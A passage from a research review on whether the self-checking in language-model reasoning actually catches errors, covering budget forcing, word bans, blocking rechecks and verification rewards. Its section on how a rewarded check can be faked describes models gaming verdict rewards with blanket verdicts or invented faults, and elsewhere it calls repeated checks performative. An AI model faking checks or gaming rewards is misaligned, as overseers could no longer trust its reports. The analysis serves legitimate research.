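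The second remedy, which needed no expert explanations, added either CIR or SR to the reward for a correct answer. Rewarding one metric generally raised the other, and accuracy stayed about the same as with outcome reward alone. A model could raise SR by copying the question into its reasoning, so the researchers also scored the text after removing paraphrases of the question, and the improvement remained. They did not report a similar safeguard for CIR, which a model could raise by becoming worse at answering early without reasoning any better.

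With the added rewards, the models reached similar accuracy, but their reasoning had more influence on their answers. So on these tasks, outcome reward alone did little to favor reasoning that influenced the answer over reasoning that did not.

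## What happens when models are made to check more or less

Researchers can also change how much a model checks without retraining it. They can make it continue when it would otherwise stop, or block a check that it has started to write. If the checks catch errors, accuracy should rise with more checking and fall with less. If they don't, accuracy should change little, unless the intervention disturbs the reasoning in some other way.

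### Budget forcing

In January 2025, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues introduced the best-known intervention, budget forcing, in *s1*. It controls the length of a model's reasoning at run time. To shorten the reasoning, a program inserts the marker that ends it, and the model has to answer with what it has so far. To lengthen it, the program blocks that marker and appends "Wait", and the model continues reasoning.

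To build a reasoning model to try this on, the team collected 59,029 questions, had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model write out reasoning for them, and selected 1,000 examples for quality, difficulty and diversity. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to imitate these examples, which took 26 minutes on 16 processors. The team graded only 53.6% of the examples' answers as correct, but kept the others because they wanted the model to learn the reasoning process.

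In one example, the resulting model, s1-32B, counts the letter r in "raspberry", gets 2 and is about to stop. After the program appends "Wait", the model rereads the question, recounts the letters and answers 3.

On AIME 2024, budget forcing raised accuracy from 50% to 57%. The exam has 30 problems and the model answered each one once, so it solved two more problems with budget forcing. Accuracy levelled off at about six insertions, and blocking the end marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

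The choice of word mattered little. With two forced continuations, the model solved one more AIME problem with "Wait" than with "Hmm", "Alternatively" or no added word. On MATH-500, accuracy stayed at 93.0% with "Wait" or "Hmm" but fell to 90.2% when the program blocked the end marker and added nothing.

### Cutting reasoning short and extending it

The *s1* results drew attention because accuracy rose steadily with the length of reasoning, as it had for OpenAI's o1 model. In *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, Wu (2025) tested the two controls separately and found that most of the rise came from accuracy being lower when reasoning was cut short.

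Wu imposed length limits on s1-32B and three other models, two of which had never learned from long reasoning traces. Accuracy rose along a similar curve in all four as the limit was relaxed, because a tight limit forces a model to answer before it has finished, and a looser one lets it finish a few more problems. The top of each curve is the model's score without a limit. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's curve has a different cause, because each point is a later stage of training, at which the model both wrote more and solved more.

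Appending "Wait" gave inconsistent results. With one insertion, s1-32B solved a problem it had previously failed. With two, it solved a different problem but failed the first again. After more than four, its accuracy fluctuated as it switched between right and wrong answers on a single problem. Wu gives the example of a model asked whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger. It starts with the wrong answer, corrects it after one "Wait", and returns to the wrong answer after the next.

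Wu also counted how often the answers changed, using two or three runs of the same 30 AIME problems:

| Model | Accuracy: first response, one "Wait", two | Answer unchanged by first "Wait" | Response to second "Wait" copies the previous one exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3%, 30.0%, 30.0% | 85.0% | 86.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 13.3%, 14.4%, 15.6% | 85.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 15.6%, 16.7%, 18.9% | 70.0% | 1.1% |
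| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 77.8%, 77.8%, 77.8% | 98.9% | 55.6% |

The last row is the most relevant, because R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is the only one of the four models that normally writes long reasoning with checks. It gave about 20 wrong answers in 90 responses, and the first "Wait" changed only one answer in total. More than half of its responses to the second "Wait" repeated the previous response word for word. Copying a solution also copies any mistake in it, so these responses are close to performative checks, even when they open with phrases like "Let's re-check this". Raising the sampling temperature reduced the copying, but it also considerably lowered accuracy for most of the models.

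### Why accuracy rises and then falls

More insertions can leave a model less accurate than it was without any. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, repeatedly appended "Wait" to the reasoning of three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. On GSM8K, one model's accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as its average reasoning grew from 385 tokens to 1,100. Accuracy then fell to 70.3% at nearly 16,000 tokens. The other combinations of model and benchmark followed the same pattern.

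The team argues that even the early gain is an illusion. In their explanation, extra thinking makes the model's answers more varied without making them better. They illustrate this with answers that lie on a line. The model's answers follow a bell curve with centre $\mu_\pi$ and variance $\sigma_\pi^2$, and the reward is another bell curve with centre $\mu_r$ and variance $\sigma_r^2$. If $\Delta$ is the distance between the centres and $S = \sigma_\pi^2 + \sigma_r^2$, the average reward is

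$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi S}}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\Delta^2}{2S}\right)$$

This is largest when $S = \Delta^2$. For example, suppose $\Delta = 3$, $\sigma_r^2 = 1$, and the centre of the model's answers stays fixed. If the model always gives nearly the same answer, the average reward is about 0.004. It rises to 0.081 when the variance of the answers reaches 8, because some of them land near the reward's peak. At a variance of 99, it falls to 0.038 because most of them land far away.

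Ghosal and colleagues then measured the entropy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers, which is higher when the answers are more varied. On MATH-500, entropy rose from 0.02 to 0.12 while accuracy improved slightly, then to 3.0 as accuracy fell below its starting point. The last value is hard to interpret because an entropy of 3 corresponds to at least eight equally likely answers per question, yet the model was still right 78.3% of the time. The measure may therefore partly reflect different wordings of the same answer.

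The explanation fits the decline better than the early gain. If extra thinking only replaced each answer with another random draw from the same distribution, average accuracy would stay the same. If it also spread the draws more widely, accuracy would fall on any question the model usually gets right, and the model started with 82.2% of its GSM8K answers right. To gain 5.1 points, the added thinking must have corrected at least 29% of the wrong answers, and more if it also made some right ones wrong. Unless many of the corrections only fixed the format of an answer, the first few insertions were much more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, as useful checking would be. By the same reasoning, the later insertions made at least a fifth of the right answers wrong.

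With a limit of 16,000 tokens, the smallest model could make about forty separate attempts at a GSM8K problem and give the most common answer, which raised accuracy by 10.1%. Using the same number of tokens on repeated "Waits" lowered accuracy by 11.8%. A check usually starts from the mistakes in the previous attempt, a problem that a fresh attempt avoids.

### An inserted "Wait" and a chosen one

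None of this evidence on extra checking comes from a model trained directly with outcome reward. s1-32B and the distilled models learned their checking by imitation, and Muennighoff and colleagues left it to future work to test how models trained with reinforcement learning would respond.

Budget forcing also adds "Wait" where it is unlikely to help. *Oops, Wait* (2026) tracks the probability of the answer during reasoning and separates uses of "wait" before that probability jumps from those after. Before the jump, "wait" tends to introduce a reconsideration or extend a line of thought. After it, the word tends to introduce a double-check or a summary of the result. The "Wait" that budget forcing appends when the model tries to stop nearly always comes after the jump. In Tsui's experiments, by contrast, the word came directly after a planted error and raised the recovery rate to between 70%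 and 90%.

A model that chooses when to write "wait" can also use the word selectively. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inherited, Not Invented* by giving models two versions of a partial solution, one correct and one with an arithmetic error. They recorded whether the model wrote "wait", "hmm", "actually" or a similar word within the next two sentences. The hit rate is the share of faulty versions that drew such a word, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct versions that did. The team combined them into a measure from signal detection theory,

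$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

where $z$ converts a rate into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If a model writes the word after half of the errors and a fifth of the correct steps, $d'$ is 0.84. If it writes the word more freely, after 80% of the errors and 40% of the correct steps, $d'$ is 1.09, so the word has become a better signal of error despite twice as many false alarms.

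OLMo-3 is an open model family whose developers released its intermediate stages. Its base model already wrote "wait" about 5 times per thousand tokens, and outcome-reward training raised this to about 13. After training, the word distinguished errors from correct steps more reliably, but it also appeared more often after correct steps. This is direct evidence that outcome reward can make checking text more responsive to errors while also producing more needless checks. The evidence comes from a single training run, however, and Kou and colleagues found that a different GRPO recipe applied to the same base model did not produce a similar increase in "wait".

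### Banning the words

The opposite intervention is to stop the model from writing such words. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* by reducing the probability of certain words to almost zero. They chose the words that most often marked a new step in QwQ-32B's reasoning, including "wait", "hmm", "check" and "verify", as well as ordinary words such as "but", "now" and "any".

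They tested the ban on three text models that they class as trained with reinforcement learning:

| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Reduction in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3% → 95.5% | 73.3% → 71.3% | 66.7% → 68.0% | 16–31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0% → 96.0% | 70.0% → 69.3% | 59.3% → 62.7% | 23–28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% → 96.7% | 81.3% → 83.3% | 66.7% → 64.4% | 13–16% |

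The AIME figures come from five runs of 30 problems, so a 2-point change is three responses out of 150. The ban had no clear effect on accuracy, but it made the reasoning noticeably shorter.

These models may still need to check their work, though they evidently do not need the words. In one example, Qwen3-32B normally went through much the same algebra five times, with remarks such as "let me check again" in between. Under the ban, it used none of the usual phrases but still rejected one root of an equation as invalid and substituted its solution into both original equations, a check that could have exposed a mistake.

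In *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026) banned a longer list of reflective words in two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. These models also used other words to verify their work. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the ban raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 21.6% to 23.4% and lowered it on GSM8K from 91.2% to 89.5%. Banning randomly chosen words instead gave 20.1% and 88.8%, so banning the reflective words was, if anything, less harmful to accuracy.

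The AIME result is weak evidence about whether checking helps, because the team limited responses to 4,096 tokens. Without such a tight limit, the same model averages about 11,000 tokens on these problems and solves more than half of them. Under the limit, anything that shortens the reasoning lets more responses reach an answer, even if it removes useful checks along with useless ones.

Some models never learned to use "wait", which makes them a natural version of the same experiment. Kou and colleagues examined 18 outcome-reward runs that started from base models in which the word was nearly absent. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, yet in 17 of the runs "wait" stayed below 0.05 occurrences per thousand tokens, and phrases such as "hold on" and "let me check" did not replace it. One of these models is the trained Mistral-Small-24B from *SimpleRL-Zoo*. Zeng and colleagues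 had found verification or backtracking in about half of its responses to olympiad problems, so a model can apparently learn to check under outcome reward without adopting the vocabulary, and a study that counts "wait" would miss that checking.

### Blocking the checks themselves

Banning words can leave the checks in place, so a better test has to find and block the checks themselves. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attempted this in *Self-Verification Dilemma*. They used GPT-5 to label four models' reasoning steps and divided reflection into rethinks, where the model changes its strategy, and rechecks, where it verifies an intermediate result it has already obtained.

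For Qwen3-8B, rechecks made up 40% to 58% of reflective steps, and about 85% to 95% of the rechecks only confirmed the earlier result. This confirmation rate is similar to the one Kang and colleagues found for checks on final answers, and the base-rate objection applies to it too. The rate also seems to depend on the material, since about 30% of the rechecks in a separate collection of 10,000 labelled examples had found or corrected an error. The labels may also be unreliable. Kou and colleagues found that using a language-model judge could reverse the trend in revisions that human annotators saw.

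During reasoning, a small classifier detects a sentence that starts a recheck, and a search program retrieves the 30 most similar past cases from that collection. If more than 80% of those rechecks were needless, the program inserts "This result does not require further checking, let me proceed to the next step." The team compared this selective method with one that inserts the same sentence at every detected recheck. The table gives averages over five sets of mathematics problems.

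| Model | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, all rechecks blocked | Accuracy, selected rechecks blocked | Tokens saved, all | Tokens saved, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.0% | 79.6% | 81.4% | 11.4% | 8.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.7% | 64.2% | 65.8% | 11.0% | 7.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 82.9% | 81.2% | 83.5% | 12.7% | 8.9% |

The paper's abstract reports savings of up to 20.3% with accuracy maintained, but that figure comes from the method that blocks every recheck. The selective method saved at most 16.8%, on MATH-500.

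Blocking every recheck increased the number of wrong answers by 7% to 10%. This is fairly good evidence that rechecks as a group improve accuracy, since the loss appeared in all three models even though they could still rethink. The loss was smaller than the 3.8 points Qwen3-8B lost when Kang and colleagues stopped it at its first answer, which removed rethinks too. Selective blocking changed accuracy by less than a point in either direction, which is within the sampling error. Many rechecks can therefore be dropped, though they aren't necessarily performative, and similar past cases give some indication of which ones.

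The models sometimes kept checking even after the inserted text said it was unnecessary. When the program inserted only "No need to check", a model could respond with another "Wait, but let me check", creating a loop. The longer sentence worked better, but the team still had to switch off the detector for three steps after each insertion to avoid loops.

Blocking checks can also remove other reasoning. *ReflCtrl* (2025) reduces reflection by altering a model's activations, much as Zhu and colleagues had increased it. On GSM8K, this cut the tokens in reflective steps by 75% to 85% and the rest of the reasoning by 34% to 44%. A change in accuracy after this kind of intervention could come from losing the checks or from losing the other reasoning.

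### Easy and hard problems

A small average effect can result from larger effects that cancel. In the earlier calculation of net gain, the same check raised accuracy by 2.25 points on harder questions and lowered it by 0.35 points on easier ones. Banning that check would leave average accuracy almost unchanged on a benchmark with six or seven easy questions for each hard one, even though accuracy on the hard questions would fall by 2.25 points.

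Models seem to check their work on easier questions as well as hard ones. Long and colleagues found the highest share of reflective steps on MATH-500, which is easier than AIME. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) reports that the number of reflection words rises with problem complexity, in GPT-OSS and Qwen3 as well as in distilled models. These findings are compatible because responses to hard problems are much longer, so they can contain more checks in total even if checks make up a smaller share of their steps.

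The word ban lowered some models' scores much more on hard problems than on easy ones. Wang, Feng and colleagues repeated it on three smaller Qwen3 models, which had learned to reason by distillation. On AMC 2023, the easiest set, their scores fell about as little as Qwen3-32B's. They fell by more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025, while Qwen3-32B's stayed roughly level. The team concludes that distilled models depend on the banned words because they learned them as part of the structure of reasoning, whereas a model trained with reinforcement learning can check in other ways. But Qwen3-32B is also more than twice as large as any of the three, and a larger model may be better at finding substitutes for the banned words.

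## Rewarding the check itself: process supervision and verification rewards

Outcome reward does not score a check separately, so an obvious remedy is to add a reward for it. Suppose a model reaches a wrong answer, judges it to be wrong, and then solves the problem on a second attempt. Outcome reward gives this rollout the same score as one that was right from the start. Process supervision would also score the individual steps, including the mistaken one. A verification reward would score the model's verdict on its first answer, which would be correct even if the second attempt had failed. A repair reward would score the recovery from the wrong start. These rewards can favour different models, since a model that judges answers well may still be unable to fix the wrong ones.

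Early work on process supervision, such as OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), relied on people to label the steps of a solution. Verification rewards avoid this expense because a program that can check an answer can also check a model's judgment of that answer.

### Rewarding a grade

*Trust, But Verify* (Liu, Liang and colleagues), the source of the outcome-only models that barely improved at judging their own work, also proposes a method with a verification reward, called RISE. In each training step, the model attempts 1,024 problems eight times each. A program then places each of 128 of the resulting solutions in a new prompt with the problem and the marking rules, and the model writes a short critique and a grade. Grades use the same scale as the rewards for solutions: 1 for a right answer, −0.5 for a wrong one, and −1 for an answer in the wrong format. A critique earns 1 if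 its grade matches the score the program already gave the solution, and −0.5 if it doesn't. Both the solutions and the critiques are then used to update the same model.

The table compares outcome reward alone with RISE, averaged over five sets of mathematics problems.

| Model size | Problems solved | Own solutions graded correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 24.0% → 24.4% | 26.8% → 74.5% |
| 3 billion | 32.5% → 33.5% | 35.8% → 74.3% |
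| 7 billion | 41.7% → 42.9% | 46.6% → 69.2% |

Grading accuracy improved by 23 to 48 percentage points, while solving accuracy improved by about one point or less. Adding more grading prompts kept improving grading but did not steadily improve solving. When the model practised grading on solutions from a finished model trained only on outcome rewards, instead of on its own latest solutions, it solved about as many problems but graded its own work much less accurately.

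At run time, the team sampled four solutions per problem and took a majority vote, giving more weight to answers whose solutions had received good grades. This weighting raised accuracy over an unweighted vote by 1.9 points for the largest model and by 0.2 points for the 3-billion-parameter model.

### Comparing the grades with blanket verdicts

These grading scores depend heavily on how many problems the model solves. The outcome-only models scored within 5 points of what they would have got by approving every solution. On hard problems, a model can score well by rejecting every solution, so RISE has to beat that baseline. The next table compares the largest RISE model with both baselines, which are calculated from the share of problems solved and treat all failing grades as the same.

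| Problems | Approving everything | Rejecting everything | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 74.8% | 25.2% | 83.8% |
| AMC 2023 | 55.9% | 44.1% | 72.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 36.7% | 63.3% | 65.9% |
| Minerva | 34.6% | 65.4% | 48.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 12.5% | 87.5% | 75.0% |

On MATH-500 and AMC, RISE clearly beats both accepting every solution and rejecting every solution, so its grades contain information about which solutions are right. On AIME and Minerva, rejecting everything would have scored better, and on AIME this holds at all three model sizes. For the smallest model, rejecting everything would have scored 75.6% across the five sets, slightly above RISE's 74.5%.

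A model's grades can be informative even if they are less accurate overall than giving every solution the same grade. For example, a model that rejected 77% of wrong AIME solutions and approved 61% of right ones would also score 75%. But the large improvement on AIME, from 21.7% under outcome reward alone, could also come mostly from stricter grading. We would need the accuracy on right and wrong solutions separately to tell whether the model got better at distinguishing them or mostly rejected more solutions.

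### Checking while solving

A model that grades solutions well in a separate prompt may still check its own work badly while solving a problem. Liu and colleagues looked for a benefit during problem solving by selecting responses that contained words such as "verify", "recheck" or "validate". For the largest model, the share of such responses rose from 5.5% with outcome reward alone to 6.5% with RISE, and the accuracy of those responses rose from 26.7% to 33.2%.

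Most of that gain comes from a handful of AMC responses. Accuracy on AMC rose from 8.7% (2 of 23 correct) to 38.5% (10 of 26). The average gain across the other four sets was only 0.7 points, and accuracy on Minerva fell. The results for the smaller models are less reliable because several figures are identical under both measures, apparently by mistake.

Even a larger gain would not have shown that the checks worked, because a response can contain "verify" and be right for other reasons. The team's best evidence of better checking within a solution is still one pair of responses about multiples of 30.

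### Training on verdicts alone

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues rewarded models only for correctly judging whether their own solutions were right, not for solving the problems. The table compares these models with models trained only to solve problems. Judging accuracy was measured on solutions written by another model.

| Qwen2.5 model | Problems solved: solving reward, verdict reward | Average length in tokens: solving reward, verdict reward | Judging accuracy: solving reward, verdict reward |
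|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2%, 21.7% | 1,604, 1,227 | 46.0%, 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 28.5%, 29.5% | 3,273, 1,936 | 55.2%, 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 38.9%, 38.4% | 4,458, 1,152 | 68.8%, 69.5% |

The team concludes that training a model to judge also improves its solving, while training it to solve hardly improves its judging. The latter holds for the two smaller models but not for the largest, which judged almost as well after training to solve as after training to judge.

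The first half depends on how much the solving reward achieved, which may not be much. With majority voting, the smallest model scored 52.2% on MATH-500 before training, 54.2% after training with the solving reward and 55.2% after training with the verdict reward. The largest model scored 70.9% on MATH-500 after training with the solving reward. Liu and colleagues had measured the same instruction-tuned model at 73.8% with no further training, although their test settings were different. If the solving reward adds so little, matching it is weak evidence of transfer.

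The team's test with planted errors is more convincing. Outcome reward had barely helped on this test, but the verdict-trained model recovered from the errors significantly more often than either the original model or the solving-trained one. It was no better at solving problems overall than the solving-trained model, so general ability is unlikely to explain the difference. This is the best evidence in these studies that rewarding verdicts can improve the checks a model makes while solving. However, the test did not include unaltered solutions, so it does not show whether the model also raised more false alarms.

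Chen and colleagues attribute the shorter responses to the loss of what they call "fake" verification, checks that have little effect on the answer. They did not count checks before and after training, so this explanation is a hypothesis. The responses could also be shorter because practice at giving verdicts makes a model terser.

The team then combined the two rewards. Compared with the solving reward alone, alternating between periods of solving practice and verdict practice raised average accuracy by 2.5, 0.9 and 1.4 points, from the smallest model to the largest. Mixing both kinds of practice in every step, which is closer to RISE, raised the smallest model's accuracy by 0.9 points, left the middle model's unchanged and lowered the largest model's by 1.7 points.

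### A verdict without any checking text

A model can learn to judge its answers without writing a check at all. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LaSeR*, read the verdict from the probability of one token. They chose a token that the model otherwise never uses and measured its probability $p$ immediately after the end of a solution. Before training, $\ln p$ is close to −23 whatever the solution. The model's score for its own solution is

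$$r_s = 0.1 \times (\ln p + 23)$$

Training pushes this score towards 1 for right solutions and 0 for wrong ones, and a score above 0.5 counts as approval. This training raises the token's probability to about two in a million after a right solution but leaves it near one in ten billion after a wrong one. Both probabilities are too small to affect what the model writes.

The team measured how well a model judges solutions with the harmonic mean of its accuracy on right solutions and its accuracy on wrong ones. Unlike the average used for RISE, this measure is zero for a model that approves or rejects everything. For Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 49.2 with GRPO alone to 79.6 with the added training, while problem-solving accuracy rose only from 41.8% to 42.7%. Without a further step that fed the model's own scores back into its reward, judging was just as good at 79.9, but problem-solving accuracy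 fell to 41.1%.

The figure for GRPO alone needs careful interpretation, because a coin toss would score 50, but so would a lenient judge with real ability, such as one that approves 90% of right solutions and rejects 35% of wrong ones. The comparison is also uneven, because the GRPO model had to write a verdict in response to an unfamiliar prompt. The added training worked less well outside mathematics, where judging scores reached only 65 to 70 during training.

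Yang and colleagues' result suggests that a model can distinguish many of its right solutions from its wrong ones without any visible checking. However, the score can't help the model correct its answer, because it comes after the solution has ended. A program has to use the score to choose among several solutions.

### Verdicts that decide what happens next

In RISE and LaSeR, a verdict has no effect on the answer the model has already given. In *S2r*, by contrast, the model tries again after a verdict of "incorrect" and ends its response after a verdict of "correct". Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) first fine-tuned three models on between 3,111 and 4,614 examples in which attempts at a problem alternate with verdicts.

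The team then compared two kinds of reinforcement learning. The outcome-level version gives the whole response +1 if the last attempt is right and −1 otherwise. The process-level version scores every attempt for correctness and every verdict for accuracy. It compares each attempt or verdict with others that follow the same history of successes and failures, so it also works as a repair reward.

For example, suppose 40% of second attempts succeed after the model correctly rejects a wrong first attempt. Their average reward is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so a successful repair has an advantage of +1.2 and a failed one −0.8, ignoring a term that keeps the model close to its starting point. The correct rejection earns its own reward even if the repair fails, whereas under the outcome-level version it would share the penalty for the failed repair.

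The table gives average accuracy over seven sets of mathematics problems.

| Starting model | After imitation | Then outcome-level reward | Then process-level reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.7% | 40.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 42.4% | 44.1% | 44.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 59.3% | 62.4% | 62.0% |

The more detailed reward did not make the models better at solving problems. Only the Llama models showed a difference of more than half a point between the two rewards, and they scored higher with outcome reward. The other differences are negligible, since a single AMC problem changes the seven-set average by almost 0.4 points.

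The effects on checking were more distinct in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Process-level reward produced the larger gain in overall verdict accuracy. Outcome-level reward more consistently raised the share of wrong answers that the model rejected and the share of approved answers that were right. Ma and colleagues suggest this is because these two measures directly affect the final answer, while process-level reward promotes accurate verdicts wherever they occur. With either reward, the model corrected more of its wrong first answers and changed fewer of its right ones to wrong ones.

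Outcome reward can therefore improve checks without scoring them, at least when the model starts with examples of working checks and each verdict decides whether it tries again. By contrast, in the very small transformers that Yu, Xia and colleagues trained, verdicts mostly became more lenient, perhaps because false rejections used up the models' limited steps. The evidence for improvement comes from one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using a specially designed format, and ordinary reasoning models can write "let me verify" without giving a verdict.

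### Training the repair

Yin and colleagues, whose September 2026 paper argued that outcome reward never singles out the moment of repair, tried to teach repair directly. They used a form of distillation, which provides a target for each token instead of the reward used in the other methods. The model writes a response to a problem. A second copy of the model, the teacher, receives both that response and the correct solution. At every token, training moves the model's prediction of the next token towards the teacher's.

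Earlier versions of this method kept the teacher fixed, which taught repair poorly. At the end of wrong responses, the fixed teacher assigned an average probability of 94.5% to stopping, even though it had the correct solution. Where a response had gone on to reconsider, the teacher assigned a probability of only 22.0% to the word that signaled this, such as "Wait". The team therefore replaced the teacher with the latest version of the model after every update. To control length, they also trained the model on shorter rewrites of its own responses, keeping only those with correct answers.

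They trained Qwen3 models with the thinking mode switched off. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of competition problems.

| Model size | Untrained | GRPO | Fixed teacher | Updated teacher and short rewrites | Untrained, thinking mode on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 9.2% | 10.9% | 10.4% | 26.9% | 36.9% |
| 4 billion | 17.6% | 18.5% | 22.9% | 61.9% | 60.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.5% | 20.3% | 30.4% | 66.0% | 62.1% |

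At 8 billion parameters, the new method more than tripled accuracy, but the last column shows that the untrained model already came within 4 points of that result with its thinking mode on. Its responses in that mode averaged 18,120 tokens, and the trained model's averaged 17,561 with the mode off. Much of the training may have taught the model to work with thinking mode off as it already did with the mode on.

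Length alone does not explain the gain. When the team extended the fixed-teacher model's responses to 16,384 tokens by appending "Wait", accuracy stayed at about 31%. In another test, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model's accuracy rose from 56.2% to 63.6% while average length hardly changed.

Yin and colleagues used a fixed set of wrong responses to see what the 8-billion-parameter model had learned. Over 200 training steps, the probability of stopping at the end of a wrong response fell from 92.6% to 26.3%. The probability of the reconsidering word, at places where one had appeared, rose from 30.1% to 77.0%. The test contained no right answers, so it does not show whether the model became equally reluctant to stop after those. It also did not count how many wrong answers the model went on to correct.

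### How a rewarded check can be faked

A check that earns a reward of its own can still be performative, because the model may find a way to earn the reward without looking for errors. The simplest way is to give the same verdict every time. Let $q$ be the share of right solutions among those a model has to judge. If it approves a share $a$ of the right ones and rejects a share $b$ of the wrong ones, its verdicts are correct with probability

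$$qa + (1-q)b$$

A competent judge with $a = b = 0.8$ gives correct verdicts 80% of the time at any $q$. If only 10% of solutions are right, rejecting everything is correct 90% of the time, so training would favour that over competent judging. If half are right, accepting or rejecting everything is correct only 50% of the time, well below the competent judge's 80%.

Chen and colleagues therefore gave their models equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to judge, and Yang and colleagues gave more weight to whichever kind was rarer. This balancing removes the reward for giving every solution the same verdict, although a model could still judge a solution by superficial signs such as its length.

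The way a model checks its answers can also bias its verdicts. Ma and colleagues compared two ways of checking an answer: solving the problem again and using some other method. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved MATH-500 problems again, it correctly judged 91% of its right first answers but only 57% of its wrong ones. With other methods, it correctly judged 83% of the right answers and 68% of the wrong ones. The team used these other methods in its training examples despite their lower overall accuracy, because a model that approves most answers can look accurate when most of them are right.

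A model can also give the right verdict for invented reasons. In the appendix of *Trust, But Verify*, a RISE model critiques a solution to an AIME geometry problem. It lists four faults, including the misuse of two theorems, and gives a failing grade, but it declares each result incorrect without recalculating any. Since this model gets only one AIME problem in eight right, a failing grade will usually be correct whatever the critique contains.

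This repeats the original problem with outcome reward, with the grade in place of the final answer and the critique in place of the reasoning. A critique that invents a fault earns the same reward as one that finds a real fault if both lead to the same grade. Training will favour finding real faults only to the extent that doing so makes the grades more accurate.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (November 2025), DeepSeek trained a language model as a verifier to find faults in mathematical proofs and grade them, because a program cannot mark a proof by comparing its last line with a reference answer. If the reward depended only on the grade, the verifier could earn full reward on a flawed proof by grading it correctly and inventing the flaws. DeepSeek therefore had another model judge whether the criticisms were real and justified the grade, and included that judgement in the verifier's reward. That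 model can also make mistakes, but confirming a specific fault is usually easier than searching a whole proof for one.

Training can reward the wording of a check as well. Yin and colleagues' method directly raises the probability of "Wait" wherever the teacher favours it, and a model can match that target without learning what to write next. The large gains in accuracy suggest that their models learned more than to produce the word. Still, once training has targeted the probability of "Wait", that probability is a poor measure of whether a model repairs its errors. A model could similarly game a reward for the causal importance of its reasoning.

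### Removing surplus text

Another approach is to remove the text that follows a right answer instead of scoring the checks. Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*. They first trained Qwen3-4B-Base with rewards for correctness and format, and found that checking words became more common both before and after the right answer first appeared. For the same problem, successful rollouts also repeated their answers more often than unsuccessful ones.

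The team argues that GRPO reinforces this repetition because it occurs in successful rollouts. But that correlation alone is not enough to increase the behavior. The increase after the right answer would make more sense if the behavior spread from places where checking helps.

Their remedy is to edit the rollouts during training. A program finds the first sentence where the right answer appears, then looks for a nearby point where the model can conclude with that answer. It cuts the remaining reasoning and has the model write a new ending. The shortened version scores 1, a correct rollout without such a cut scores 0, and a wrong one scores −1. The original and the shortened version share an opening, so the team excludes that opening from the original's update. Otherwise the original's lower score would discourage the steps that solved the problem.

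The table compares this method with a general length penalty. Accuracy is an average over three years of AIME, GPQA Diamond and a set of programming problems, and length is relative to the untrained model.

| Qwen3 model | Accuracy: untrained, length penalty, editing | Length: length penalty, editing |
|---|---|---|
| 4B-Thinking | 71.8%, 70.5%, 72.3% | 98.0%, 72.1% |
| 8B | 63.6%, 62.6%, 63.9% | 95.7%, 77.7% |
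| 30B-A3B-Thinking | 80.8%, 79.1%, 79.8% | 94.1%, 75.3% |

Editing removed 22% to 28% of the thinking tokens with little change in accuracy, and most of the removed tokens came after the right answer had appeared. The length penalty removed far fewer tokens and lowered accuracy slightly more. An undirected preference for brevity can be much more damaging. When Yin and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter model only on its own short rewrites, without the teacher, accuracy fell to 2.4%.

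Wei and colleagues did not test whether the remaining checks became better at catching errors. The editing program has access to the right answer, but a trained model has to decide when to stop without it. If the model learned to always stop at its first answer, it would also lose the later corrections whose absence mattered when Kang and colleagues cut Qwen3-8B off at that point. Qwen3-8B's accuracy did not fall under rollout editing, so it may have kept many useful checks, or better first answers may have made up for their loss. Planting the same errors before and after training would distinguish these explanations.
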